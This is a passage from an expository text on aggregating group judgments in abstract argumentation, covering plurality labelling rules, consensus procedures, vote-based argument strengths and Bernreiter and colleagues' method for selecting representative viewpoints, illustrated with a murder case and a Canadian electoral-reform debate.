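Rahwan and Tohmé first studied how to combine labellings in 2010, and they extended that work with Awad and others. Their argument-by-argument plurality rule gives each argument the label that the most voters chose, and gives no result if there is a tie for first place. For the 100 ballots, it labels a and b "in" and c "out", which is not a legal labelling.

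Awad and colleagues prove that plurality never accepts two arguments in conflict if every ballot is legal. A label can win with less than half the votes, so overlapping majorities cannot explain this. The proof instead uses the fact that anyone who accepts an argument must reject its attackers. Let in(a) and out(a) be the numbers of voters who label a in and out. If plurality accepted both a and b, then

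out(b) ≥ in(a) > out(a) ≥ in(b) > out(b),

which is impossible. The 25 voters who accept both arguments break the first step, because 65 people accept a but only 40 reject b.

In the murder case, legal ballots always give a legal result unless there is a tie. Each argument has only one attacker, so on a legal ballot the argument is in exactly when its attacker is out. The argument therefore gets as many "in" votes as its attacker gets "out" votes, and vice versa. Awad and colleagues extend this result to every framework in which each argument has at most one attacker that can be undecided in a legal labelling.

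With two such attackers, plurality can fail even if all the ballots are legal. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, represent the doctrinal paradox as a framework of this kind. In the contract case, p and "not p" attack each other, as do q and "not q". Both "not p" and "not q" attack r, and r attacks "not r". The original three judges all cast legal ballots, but plurality rejects "not p", "not q" and r, so the court rejects liability even though it also rejects both arguments against it. No member of the accepted set, {p, q, not r}, attacks another, but the set is not admissible because no member attacks r.

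Allowing voters to be undecided creates further ways to fail. Suppose that two arguments attack a third. One voter is undecided about the first attacker and rejects the second, while another rejects the first and is undecided about the second. Both are therefore undecided about the third argument. A third voter rejects both attackers and accepts the third argument. Plurality voting rejects both attackers but leaves the third argument undecided, although no objection to it remains.

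Other rules face similar limits. Awad and colleagues prove four impossibility theorems that resemble those for propositions. The murder case illustrates one of them if a also attacks c. Suppose half the voters accept a, the other half accept b, and everyone rejects c. A rule that respects unanimity must reject c. If it also treats all voters and all arguments alike, it must give a and b the same label. But c can be rejected only if exactly one of a and b is accepted, so no such rule can label the arguments consistently.

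That proof depends on a tie, but the example of the three judges is enough to prove another of the four theorems without one. Each of the arguments r, "not p" and "not q" has one judge who accepts it and two who reject it. A rule that treats all judges equally and all arguments equally must therefore give the three arguments the same label. They cannot all be "in", because two of them attack r, and they cannot all be "out", because r would then have no accepted attacker. The only legal label left is "undecided", which no judge chose.

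### Group positions that every member can defend

Caminada and Pigozzi propose three procedures meant to keep members from having to defend a group decision that contradicts their own views. They describe each procedure as a meeting led by a chair. Members' labellings need only be admissible: every accepted argument has all its attackers rejected, and every rejected argument has at least one accepted attacker. Members may leave any argument undecided without giving a reason.

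1. In the sceptical procedure, the chair accepts an argument if every member accepts it, rejects it if every member rejects it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The chair then checks the reasons. An accepted argument becomes undecided if any of its attackers is not out, and a rejected argument becomes undecided if none of its attackers is in. Each change can remove the reason for another label, so the chair repeats the check until nothing changes.
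2. In the credulous procedure, the chair accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. The same check of reasons follows.
3. The super-credulous procedure starts from the credulous result and adds what follows from it. An undecided argument becomes accepted if all its attackers are out, and rejected if one of them is in.

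The procedures can give three different results for two members judging the murder case:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | in | out | undecided |
| Member 2 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Sceptical result | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous result | in | out | undecided |
| Super-credulous result | in | out | in |

Under the sceptical procedure, every member shares every judgment the group makes. The other two procedures guarantee only that the result is compatible with each member's view, meaning that the group never accepts what a member rejects or rejects what a member accepts. The group can still take a position on a question nobody had an opinion on, as it does on c in the last row.

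To secure compatibility, the three procedures ignore how many voters hold each view. For the 100 voters, they leave every argument undecided because each argument has both supporters and opponents. The result would be the same if 99 voters approved {a,c} and one approved {b}.

The sceptical procedure can also discard a unanimous judgment. Suppose that a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. One member accepts a and d, the other accepts b and d, and both reject c. The first round keeps their agreement on c and d. But the group has accepted neither a nor b, so it has no reason to reject c, and it cannot accept d without rejecting c.

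Logicians call d a floating conclusion because everyone accepts it, but for different reasons. The philosopher John Horty considers such a conclusion less secure than one that rests on a shared argument. This is a good reason for caution when a group is establishing facts, but a weaker one when the group only has to agree on an action, as with the legislators who each had a different reason to protect a habitat.

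Caminada and Pigozzi use a distinction by Pettit to discuss whether members should defer to the majority. A witness who remembers a black getaway car can reasonably defer to several equally reliable witnesses who remember a blue one. Beliefs tied to many others, such as a view on the death penalty, are harder to give up. The case for requiring compatibility is therefore stronger in moral or political disagreements than in disagreements about what people saw.

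The choice of procedure also affects whose ballot can change the result. If one member holds every opinion of a more cautious colleague plus some additional ones, that member's ballot cannot change the sceptical result. Under the credulous procedures, the cautious colleague's ballot makes no difference.

### What to do with ballots that accept both a and b

The guarantees for these methods hold only if every ballot is a legal, or at least an admissible, labelling, though the sceptical procedure is a partial exception. In Awad and colleagues' version of the murder case, the team can discard a detective's judgment if it is not legal. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) consider such strict requirements unrealistic for online debates, where people often vote without knowing all the arguments.

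For the 100 voters, the treatment of the 25 conflicting ballots decides the case:

| Treatment of the 25 ballots | {a,c} | {b} | All undecided | Plurality result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 40 | 35 | 0 | {a,c} |
| Replace each with the nearest legal labelling | 40 | 60 | 0 | {b} |
| Make every label without a reason undecided | 40 | 35 | 25 | {a,c} |

The second row applies the repair method described earlier for the judges' ballots. Turning {a,b} into {b} changes one answer, whereas turning it into {a,c} changes two. This difference arises only because the 25 voters left c unticked. If they had also ticked c, {a,c} would have been the nearest legal labelling. The third row applies the chair's check of reasons to each ballot separately. On these ballots, neither a nor b has a rejected attacker, so both become undecided, and c then has no accepted attacker.

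The maximum-agreement rule can choose between the two viewpoints without changing the ballots. It selects {b}, which matches 155 answers, over {a,c}, which matches 145. Counting only approvals would select {a,c} instead, because voters gave a and c a combined 105 approvals and b only 60.

Illegal ballots can also break the super-credulous guarantee. Suppose that member 2 in the earlier table is undecided about a and b but rejects c because the suspect has confessed, an argument that is not on the form. The credulous first round accepts a and rejects b and c. The check then makes c undecided, because no accepted argument attacks it. In the final step, c becomes accepted because its only attacker, b, is rejected, so the group accepts an argument that member 2 rejects. The sceptical procedure avoids this problem because its results are admissible and never go beyond what all members share, whatever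 ballots they cast.

The 25 voters may not have been careless either. If the party took place at the crime scene, a and b don't conflict, and the organiser was wrong to record an attack between them. In that case the framework needs correcting, but none of the rules considered so far lets voters point this out.

### Turning votes into strengths

Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, introduced frameworks that accept any combination of votes for and against arguments. Instead of labelling each argument, their method calculates its strength. In the most studied version, the strength of an argument x with attackers y₁, y₂ and so on is

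s(x) = τ(x) × (1 − s(y₁)) × (1 − s(y₂)) × …

Here τ(x) is the support for x before any attacks, equal to its votes in favour divided by the sum of all its votes and a small positive number ε. An argument can never be stronger than its support, and strong attackers weaken it more than weak ones.

For the 100 voters, if an unticked box counts as a vote against and ε is small enough to ignore, the equations are

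s(a) = 0.65 × (1 − s(b))

s(b) = 0.60 × (1 − s(a))

s(c) = 0.40 × (1 − s(b)).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives s(a) = 0.26 + 0.39 × s(a), so s(a) is 0.26/0.61, or about 0.43. The other two strengths follow from it. The table compares them with the strengths when an unticked box counts as no vote at all:

| | Unticked box is a vote against | Unticked box is no vote (ε = 0.1) |
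|---|---|---|
| a | 0.426 | 0.520 |
| b | 0.344 | 0.480 |
| c | 0.262 | 0.519 |

In the first column, the two strongest arguments attack each other. Accepting every argument above a cut-off can never give {a,c} there, because any cut-off low enough to include c also includes b. In the second column, a cut-off of 0.5 happens to give {a,c}. The formula ranks the arguments but does not guarantee that the highest-ranked ones form a set that a person could defend as a whole.

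The second column also shows why the formula includes ε. Without it, arguments with only favourable votes would all have full support, and the equations for a and b would both reduce to s(a) + s(b) = 1, which has infinitely many solutions.

Strengths have practical advantages over labels in a public debate. In *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*, Eğilmez, Martins and Leite want a website to show stronger arguments in a larger size or a different colour, so that readers can follow how a debate develops. They argue that two or three labels would represent thousands of voters poorly, and that people would lose interest if a single vote could overturn the whole outcome.

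They also want every debate to have exactly one outcome, but the formula sometimes allows more than one. Leite and Martins proved that there is only one solution if each argument's support, multiplied by its number of attackers, is below 1, and conjectured that there is always only one. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) proved the conjecture for up to three arguments, which covers the murder case, but gave a counterexample with four. In it, a and c both attack b and d, which both attack them back, and every argument has one favourable vote. With ε = 0.1, all four arguments can have a strength of about 0.37, but a and c can also have strengths of 0.89 while b and d have 0.01, or the other way round.

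Dividing each argument's initial support by the total number of arguments restores a single solution, but it makes rankings depend on irrelevant arguments. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, one argument in a debate of six has a strength of 0.7074 and another has 0.7058. Adding 1,000 unrelated arguments reverses their order, with the first at 0.9074 and the second at 0.97.

### Voting on the attacks

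Eğilmez and colleagues let people vote on attacks as well as arguments. They multiply the strength of each attacker by the support for its attack, so an unpopular attack weakens its target only slightly. In their example, someone posts "I like turtles" as an attack on a proposal to ban smoking. The statement gets 19 votes in favour and one against, but the attack gets only four in favour and 36 against. If the votes on attacks don't count, the statement helps reduce the proposal's strength to 0.02. Counting the votes on all the attacks in the debate raises it to about 0.35.

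This lets the 25 voters in the murder case say that a and b are compatible. Suppose they vote against both attacks between a and b, everyone else votes for both, and an unticked box again counts as a vote against an argument. Each attack then has support of 0.75, and the strengths of a and b rise to about 0.46 and 0.39. The voters' objection affects the result, but the method still does not settle whether the group may accept a and b together.

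Weighted argumentation frameworks assign a number to each attack, which can come from votes. A group can then set a budget and ignore attacks whose combined weight stays within it. If the budget covers both attacks between a and b, the group may accept {a,b}, which the original framework rules out. This makes sense if voters have good reason to doubt the attacks, but it can also hide a real contradiction. Bernreiter and colleagues instead keep Dung's definition of a viewpoint and use approvals only to choose among viewpoints, so a person could defend each position they select.

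## Representing voters by several consistent viewpoints

A government that opens an online consultation may only want to know which positions its citizens hold. Unlike a court, which must give one verdict, it can then publish several viewpoints, each of which a person could defend. Bernreiter and colleagues designed their 2024 method for platforms such as Polis, where people post comments and vote on each other's.

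Polis uses statistics and machine learning to find groups of voters with similar opinions and to select comments that represent each group. Bernreiter and colleagues object that the comments for one group may contradict one another, and that it is hard to explain why the software chose them, which matters when the results inform policy.

### Two measures of representation

The method needs an argumentation framework and one approval set per voter. Each voter must approve at least one argument and may approve arguments that attack each other. The outcome is a set of at most k viewpoints, where the organiser chooses k.

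If A(i) is the approval set of voter i, a viewpoint π represents that voter to the degree

rep(i,π) = |π ∩ A(i)| / |A(i)|,

which is the share of the voter's approvals that π contains. When the organiser publishes several viewpoints, only the one that represents the voter best counts. A voter who approves two arguments therefore gets one-half, not 1, if one published viewpoint contains the first argument and another contains the second.

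Bernreiter and colleagues justify this by assuming that any voter with time to weigh every argument would arrive at a single defensible viewpoint, and they read the formula as measuring how well the ballot fits the guess that π is that viewpoint. Two different viewpoints always conflict, because otherwise their union would also answer every attack on its members, and neither would be a largest set of this kind.

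In the murder case, the viewpoints are {a,c} and {b}. Of the 100 voters, 40 approve {a,c}, 35 approve {b} and 25 approve {a,b}. Publishing both viewpoints fully represents the first two groups, but the last 25 voters get only one-half because no viewpoint contains both a and b. Likewise, no ballot with a conflict can reach 1, however many viewpoints the organiser publishes.

Core-representation divides by a different number. Let μ(i) be the largest number of voter i's approvals that any single viewpoint contains. Then

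core(i,π) = |π ∩ A(i)| / μ(i).

For the 25 voters, μ is 1, so either viewpoint core-represents them fully. The measure also allows for arguments that nobody can defend. In an example from Bernreiter and colleagues, a voter approves a, c, d and e, but no viewpoint contains d or e. The viewpoint {a,c} represents this voter to degree 0.5 but core-represents them fully.

Every voter can be fully core-represented with at most one viewpoint per voter, since each voter has a best viewpoint. This guarantee holds partly because the definition counts a voter whose approvals appear in no viewpoint as fully core-represented, even though the outcome contains nothing they approved. An organiser could use core-representation to choose the viewpoints and still report the first measure, which shows how much of the ballots the outcome leaves out.

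Even a ballot without conflicts may fall short on the first measure if it contains arguments that need defending. For such ballots, Bernreiter and colleagues prove that if at least a share α of each voter's approved arguments attack all their own attackers, some set of viewpoints represents every voter to at least the degree α. When every attack is mutual, α is 1.

### A debate about Canadian elections

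Bernreiter and colleagues apply the method to a Polis-style discussion of electoral reform in Canada. They selected eight comments. Two favour first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, and three favour proportional representation. The other three compare two proportional systems, the single transferable vote (STV) and the mixed-member system (MMP). The table counts the approvals from the 187 published ballots:

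| Argument | Content | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | Proportional systems divide opinion so much that nothing gets done | 11 |
| f2 | First-past-the-post gives more stable government | 40 |
| p1 | A party's share of seats should match its share of the vote | 111 |
| p2 | Proportional representation makes parties less partisan and more cooperative | 88 |
| p3 | Proportional representation makes policies last longer | 89 |
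| s1 | Unlike MMP, STV doesn't write parties into the electoral system | 9 |
| s2 | Naming a favourite candidate and alternatives is simple | 8 |
| m1 | MMP is simpler than STV and so more likely to win public support | 6 |

Bernreiter and colleagues drew the attacks by hand. Argument f1 attacks p1, but p1 does not attack f1. Arguments f1 and p2 attack each other, as do f2 and p3, and m1 conflicts with both s1 and s2. Each viewpoint therefore contains either f1 or both p1 and p2, either f2 or p3, and either m1 or both s1 and s2. These three choices are independent, so there are eight viewpoints.

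Counting approvals for each argument separately would not produce any of these viewpoints, because only p1 has majority approval, and p1 alone is not defended against the attack from f1.

Twenty-one of the 187 ballots, or 11 per cent, contain a conflict. Fourteen combine f2 with p3, four combine m1 with s1, and three combine f1 with p1. The paper's text describes {f1,p2} as conflict-free, but the attack graph shows a conflict, and nobody cast that ballot. The nine voters who approved {f2,p1} are a better example of mixing the two camps consistently.

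Each of the other 166 ballots is contained in at least one viewpoint. These include the most common ballot, {p1}, which 33 people cast. Those voters left out p2, the argument that defends p1 against f1, but a viewpoint that contains their ballot also includes p2.

### Four rules for choosing the viewpoints

Eight viewpoints may be too many for a summary, so the organiser needs a rule for choosing k of them:

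- The utilitarian rule maximises the average representation of the voters.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the representation of the worst-represented voter.
- The harmonic rule sorts the voters from worst to best represented, multiplies their scores by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and maximises the total.
- The maximum-coverage rule, or MaxCov, maximises the number of voters with a score of 1.

An example with four voters, three viewpoints and k = 1 separates the rules. The last four columns give the score of each viewpoint under each rule, with the winners in bold:

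| Viewpoint | Voters' scores | Utilitarian (sum) | Harmonic | Egalitarian | MaxCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | **3** | 1.08 | 0 | **3** |
| π₂ | 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.9 | **1.23** | 0.4 | 2 |
| π₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.04 | **0.5** | 0 |

In the murder case with k = 1, the utilitarian rule chooses {a,c}, which scores 52.5 against 47.5 for {b}. The approvals-only version of the maximum-agreement rule also chooses {a,c}, by 105 approvals to 60. The utilitarian margin is smaller because each voter divides one unit of influence among their approvals, whereas under the approvals-only rule a voter with two approvals has twice the influence of a voter with one.

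For the Canadian debate with k = 2, all four rules select {p1,p2,p3,s1,s2}. The utilitarian and maximum-coverage rules add {f2,p1,p2,m1}, and the egalitarian and harmonic rules add {f1,f2,m1}:

| Second viewpoint | Average representation | Minimum | Average core-representation | Fully represented voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {f2,p1,p2,m1} | 0.9378 | 0 | 0.9706 | 159 |
| {f1,f2,m1} | 0.9360 | 0.5 | 0.9697 | 154 |

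The utilitarian outcome has the higher average representation, but the difference summed over all 187 voters is one-third of a single voter's score. That outcome also leaves the three people who approved only f1 with no representation. The second outcome looks better here, unless the organiser cares mainly about how many voters get a perfect match.

The two outcomes also portray the debate differently. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two viewpoints by the number of arguments that belong to exactly one of them. In its medical example, the viewpoints for starting treatment X and for starting treatment Y are six arguments apart, but each is four away from the viewpoint for waiting. By this measure, the two viewpoints in the utilitarian pair for Canada are five apart and share p1 and p2, whereas those in the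 egalitarian pair are eight apart and share nothing. The utilitarian pair shows a disagreement among people who mostly accept proportional representation, while the egalitarian pair shows the two opposing camps.

Three viewpoints, {p1,p2,p3,s1,s2}, {f2,p1,p2,m1} and {f1,f2,m1}, are enough to bring average representation to 0.966, the most that even all eight could achieve. Together they fully represent all 166 voters whose ballots have no conflicts, and they give each of the other 21 the best score any viewpoint could.

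The egalitarian rule has a weakness when ballots contain conflicts. The two voters who approved {f1,p1} can never score more than 0.5, so the group's minimum score can't exceed 0.5 either. Once an outcome reaches that minimum, improvements for the other 185 voters make no difference under the rule. Core-representation removes the 0.5 limit.

### What a large group can claim

If the organiser publishes k viewpoints for n voters, a group of n/k voters makes up its full share of the electorate. Suppose that a single viewpoint would fully represent everyone in such a group. Bernreiter and colleagues consider two things the group might claim:

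- Strong justified representation: one of the published viewpoints fully represents every member of the group.
- Justified representation: a published viewpoint fully represents at least one member.

If every ballot matches a viewpoint exactly, the organiser can always meet the strong version. Each voter then has only one viewpoint that fully represents them, so the groups with a claim don't overlap, and at most k of them can contain n/k or more voters.

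The strong version cannot always be guaranteed because groups can overlap. Suppose four voters approve {a}, {a,c}, {a,d} and {a,e}, the viewpoints are {a,c}, {a,d} and {a,e}, and k = 2. The first voter forms a pair with each of the others, and each pair has a claim. Meeting all three claims would take three viewpoints, but only two can be chosen.

An outcome with maximum coverage always satisfies the weaker version, so the weaker version can always be met. If such an outcome failed, some group of at least n/k voters would have a claim, but the outcome would fully represent none of them. The k chosen viewpoints would then fully represent at most n − n/k voters between them. If each of these voters is counted only towards the first viewpoint that fully represents them, at least one viewpoint accounts for fewer than n/k voters. Replacing it with the viewpoint that fully represents the group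 would lose fewer than n/k voters and gain at least n/k, so the original outcome could not have had maximum coverage.

The weaker version protects more people than its definition suggests. Fewer than n/k members of any such group can be left without full representation, because n/k or more of them would form a group with its own claim to representation.

None of the other three rules guarantees justified representation, and neither does any other rule that adds up voters' scores with weights that never increase from the worst-represented voter to the best. Bernreiter and colleagues prove this with three viewpoints:

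- π₁ = {a,b,c,d}
- π₂ = {a,b,c,e,f,g,h}
- π₃ = {a,b,c,e,i,j,k}

Voters 1 and 2 approve exactly π₁, voter 3 approves {e,f,g,h}, and voter 4 approves {e,i,j,k}. Two viewpoints are to be chosen, and voters 1 and 2 have a claim to π₁ because they are half the electorate. But choosing π₁ with either π₂ or π₃ gives scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1/4, while choosing π₂ and π₃ gives 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1. For any weights of this kind, π₂ and π₃ have the higher total, so all these rules leave out π₁.

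This outcome is not obviously unfair, since every voter gets at least three-quarters of what they approved, but justified representation treats a score of 3/4 like a score of 0. It also gives no protection to small groups. In the Canadian debate with k = 2, a group needs at least 94 voters to have a claim, so the axiom does not protect the three people who approved only f1.

### How hard the viewpoints are to find

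Deciding whether k viewpoints can fully represent every voter is NP-complete. The problem is hard even with one voter who approves one argument, because the organiser must find out whether any viewpoint contains that argument. All four rules return a perfect outcome whenever one exists, so they are at least as hard to compute.

For core-representation, the same question is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class that also contains the maximum-agreement rule, even with two voters and one viewpoint. The extra difficulty comes from first calculating μ for each voter. In the proof, the first voter's ballot can reach its best score only if the viewpoint encodes a solution to a logic puzzle with as many true variables as possible. The second voter approves one of the puzzle's variables, so both voters are satisfied only if that variable is true in one of these solutions.

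A computer can list every viewpoint in time roughly proportional to 3^(m/3), where m is the number of arguments. This is trivial for eight arguments, but for 60, 3^(m/3) is about 3.5 billion. The organiser must then compare all sets of k viewpoints, and 30 viewpoints form more than two million sets of seven. Even with a complete list of viewpoints, no fast exact algorithm exists for the utilitarian, egalitarian or harmonic rule unless P = NP.

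A greedy version of each rule chooses one viewpoint at a time, adding the one that raises the score most. With 30 viewpoints and k = 7, it makes at most 210 comparisons. Greedy coverage reaches at least 63 per cent of the maximum and still guarantees justified representation. The proof is nearly the same: if a group were neglected, some step would have added a viewpoint with fewer than n/k new voters, even though the group's viewpoint would have added more.

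### Simulated debates

No collection of real debates includes both attacks and approvals, so Bernreiter and colleagues generated their own data. They created random frameworks in which a few arguments have many links, and kept 50 that had exactly ten viewpoints. They then picked five of the ten at random as the positions of five "parties" and generated 20 ballots around each. They did this five times for each framework at each of 11 noise levels, which gave 2,750 cases.

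A ballot's probability was proportional to Φ^d, where d is the number of approved arguments outside the party's viewpoint and Φ is a noise level between 0 and 1. At Φ = 0, voters approve only arguments in their party's viewpoint, though not necessarily all of them. At Φ = 0.5, a ballot with two outside arguments is a quarter as likely as one with none. At Φ = 1, every ballot is equally likely.

Representation fell as the noise increased, at about the same rate for every k from 1 to 7. Choosing three or four viewpoints for the five parties cost little, and choosing six or seven gained little. With k = 3, every rule did better than three random viewpoints, although random choice also achieved fairly high average representation. The rules differed in other ways:

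- The harmonic rule protected the worst-represented voter almost as well as the egalitarian rule.
- Maximum coverage did poorly for the worst-represented voter, and its average representation fell sharply as the noise grew.
- The utilitarian and maximum-coverage rules recovered the most party viewpoints, with the harmonic rule close behind.
- The utilitarian rule fully represented nearly as many voters as maximum coverage, which aims at nothing else.

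Bernreiter and colleagues favour the utilitarian rule because it did better than maximum coverage on most of their measures, although it can violate justified representation. They suggest the harmonic rule as a fairer compromise, and maximum coverage when the organiser wants a formal guarantee of justified representation.

Greedy versions came close to the exact rules, with one exception. The table shows the average share of the best possible score that each greedy rule reached at its worst noise level:

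| Greedy rule | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Harmonic | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.2% |
| Egalitarian | 88.4% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| MaxCov | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The egalitarian rule probably performs poorly because it has little information to guide its first steps. If every viewpoint on its own leaves some voter with nothing, all first choices tie at zero, and an arbitrary pick among them can make later choices worse.

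Bernreiter and colleagues also timed the utilitarian rule on about 100 voters, with k set to a quarter of the number of viewpoints and a limit of 45 seconds per case:

| Viewpoints | Exact: solved | Exact: average time | Greedy: solved | Greedy: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 30 of 30 | 0.03 s | 30 of 30 | 0.01 s |
| 13–17 | 30 of 30 | 0.73 s | 30 of 30 | 0.02 s |
| 18–22 | 30 of 30 | 5.63 s | 30 of 30 | 0.03 s |
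| 23–27 | 1 of 30 | 17.24 s | 30 of 30 | 0.06 s |
| 28–32 | 0 of 30 | – | 30 of 30 | 0.12 s |

The greedy version handled 256 viewpoints in 22 seconds but ran out of time with 512.

The simulations give stronger evidence for the greedy method's speed than for the choice of rule. Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2026), in *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, point out that the noise spreads ballots evenly around each party's viewpoint, which favours rules that average. They also object that all 50 frameworks have ten viewpoints and come from one type of random graph, that the published data omit the votes, and that the study judges rules by the same representation score the rules maximise. Counting how many party viewpoints a rule recovers partly avoids this circularity. But the noise model and the representation score both ignore arguments that a voter leaves out,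 so this test also favours rules built on that score.

### Who draws the attacks

In a large debate, a moderator could identify the attacks between arguments, participants could propose them, or software could extract them from the text. Bernreiter and colleagues think the software is not yet reliable enough and warn that a moderator has to be fair.

In the Canadian data, most of the conflicting ballots conflict because of a single line in the graph. Fourteen of the 21 combine f2, that first-past-the-post gives stable government, with p3, that proportional representation makes policies last longer. Someone could believe both, since a government can be stable while its successor reverses its policies. If the moderator had not drawn the attacks between these arguments, only seven ballots would contain a conflict, and two viewpoints, {f2,p1,p2,p3,s1,s2} and {f1,f2,p3,m1}, would fully represent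 179 of the 187 voters.

One-way attacks can leave voters with no influence on the result. In an example from *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a city asks residents whether to extend its night buses. The ballot has nine arguments, with three attacks and two links of support between them. The most popular argument, with 46 endorsements, is that shift workers have no way home after 23:00. Another argument, that measured demand is very low, attacks it and is itself unattacked. If Bernreiter and colleagues' method used these three attacks, there would be only one viewpoint, and it would exclude the argument about shift workers however residents voted. Any framework whose attacks never form a loop likewise has only one viewpoint.

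An organiser could use the votes to weaken the attacks. Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, test a rule that deletes an attack when the attacking argument has a lower approval rate than its target. This would save the shift workers if their argument also had the higher approval rate. The rule also limits the damage from arguments that people post to disrupt a debate but, like a budget for ignoring attacks, it can hide a real contradiction.

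### Disapproval and unread arguments

Polis lets people disapprove of comments, but the method doesn't use those disapprovals. A viewpoint's score is therefore the same whether a voter rejected one of its arguments or never read it. For example, four of the eight Canadian viewpoints fully represent the 33 people who approved only p1. Two of those four contain f2, which some of the 33 may reject.

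In a vote on arguments, short ballots are thus the easiest to satisfy, because each additional approval is another requirement that the same viewpoint must meet. In an ordinary approval election, longer ballots are easier to satisfy, because a voter who approves more candidates is more likely to get one of them. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, 2025) measures a voter's flexibility by the share of candidates the voter approves.

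Rossie and colleagues let voters accept, reject or abstain on each argument. In one of their rules, a viewpoint gains a point for each vote it agrees with and loses a point for each vote it disagrees with, while abstentions don't affect its score. If nobody abstains, this is the maximum-agreement rule with viewpoints as the only permitted outcomes.

Suppose three people accept p1 and reject f2, a fourth accepts f2, and all four abstain on everything else. The organiser has to choose between {p1,p2,p3,m1} and {f2,p1,p2,m1}. If only approvals count, the second viewpoint fully represents all four people, while the first represents only three. If rejections count too, the first viewpoint scores 5 and the second scores 1.

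Rossie and colleagues also compared their rule with maximum coverage and the utilitarian rule for k = 1. If more than half of the voters submit the same viewpoint as their ballot, the first two rules always select it, but the utilitarian rule may not. Suppose that 51 people approve exactly {a,b,c,d} and 49 approve {e,f,g,h}, with π₁ and π₂ as before. The majority's viewpoint π₁ scores 51, but π₂ scores 87.25, because it contains three-quarters of what the majority approved and everything the minority approved.

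Their model assumes that the graph is complete and that no voter accepts two conflicting arguments, so its guarantees don't cover the 21 Canadian ballots that contain conflicts. The calculation would still work on those ballots.

Voters can use a "reject" button only on arguments they see. *Representation with incomplete votes* (2026) studies platforms where each participant votes on only a few comments. If the platform decides in advance which comments to show to whom, it needs an impractical number of votes to represent people fairly. An adaptive method, which shows new participants the comments that look promising from earlier votes, can guarantee fair representation even when each person votes on a small fraction of the comments. The result concerns single comments, not viewpoints, but an organiser could use the same idea to make sure voters see the arguments on which the leading viewpoints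 differ.

### Fairness standards from committee elections

Justified representation comes from elections in which voters approve candidates for a k-member committee. Researchers have since found it too weak. Under stronger standards, a group large enough for ℓ seats, whose members have at least ℓ approved candidates in common, should get ℓ seats' worth of representation. "Proportional justified representation" requires the group's voters to approve at least ℓ winners between them, while "extended justified representation" requires at least one voter in the group to approve at least ℓ winners.

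Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, discuss a weakness of both standards. Real ballots seldom overlap enough for many groups to qualify. Newer versions, PJR+ and EJR+, require only that all the group's members approve one and the same losing candidate. Dong and Peters prove that any standard implies PJR+ if it meets four conditions:

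- A party with 31 per cent of the voters gets at least three of ten seats, and so on for other shares.
- A fair committee stays fair if its members gain approvals.
- It stays fair if losing candidates withdraw.
- It stays fair if a voter stops approving the losers.

The criticism also applies to viewpoints. Under the first measure of representation, one approval that conflicts with the rest of a voter's ballot excludes that voter from every group with a claim to representation.

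The remedy is harder to transfer. A camp with 60 per cent of the voters may deserve six of ten committee seats, but it doesn't need six viewpoints if one already contains everything its members approved. The second condition can fail too. Suppose four voters approve {f1,p3}, {p3}, {p1,p2,p3} and {f1,f2}, and the organiser publishes {p1,p2,p3,m1} and {f1,f2,m1}. Only the first voter lacks full representation, so the outcome satisfies justified representation. Now suppose the second voter also approves f1, which is already in one of the published viewpoints. The first two voters then both approve {f1,p3}. They are half the electorate, and neither is fully represented.

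Averages can also obscure unrepresented voters in committee elections. *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (2024) warns that raising a group's average satisfaction may benefit members who already have a representative while others still have none. The utilitarian rule in the Canadian debate raises the same concern.

For disapprovals, the most developed work is by Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*. In their main example, 100 voters elect ten people from three lists:

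| | List 1 (10 candidates) | List 2 (7 candidates) | List 3 (10 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | Neutral | Approve | Approve |
| 40 voters | Approve | Disapprove | Neutral |

Counting only approvals elects nobody from list 1. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals, as Polis does to find statements with broad agreement, elects all of list 3 but still leaves 40 per cent of the voters without a representative.

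Kraiczy and colleagues offer two ways to decide what the minority deserves. In the symmetric model, electing a candidate the voter approves and keeping out one the voter disapproves each count as one success. They prove that a version of proportional approval voting then guarantees every group an average number of successes close to its proportional share. This version gives a voter's first success a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. For the 40 voters, the guarantee is an average of about 4.3 successes. Excluding list 2 already gives each of them seven, so an outcome can meet the guarantee without electing anyone they support.

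In the asymmetric model, a group can block candidates without using up its right to representatives. Voters buy seats with virtual money, and opposition to a candidate acts as a tax that raises the price. This model seems closer to the aim of a consultation, because a minority that has kept an unwelcome argument out of the report still needs its own viewpoint included. Neither model yet covers arguments that attack one another, since the only restrictions on the outcome are the committee's size and the rule that a candidate cannot both win and lose.

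## Testing a rule for strategic voting and accuracy

Most voters discussed so far have reported what they believe, but a rule can give voters a reason to misreport. Rules also differ in how often they produce the correct answer when a question has one.

### A judge who misreports a premise

In the three-judge court, premise voting makes the defendant liable because p and q each pass by two votes to one. Judge 3, who believes (0,1,0), thinks the defendant should win. If judge 3 falsely denies q, that premise fails and the defendant wins. Judge 2 could get the same result by falsely denying p. Under conclusion voting, neither judge gains by lying, because a false answer on r can only help the plaintiff.

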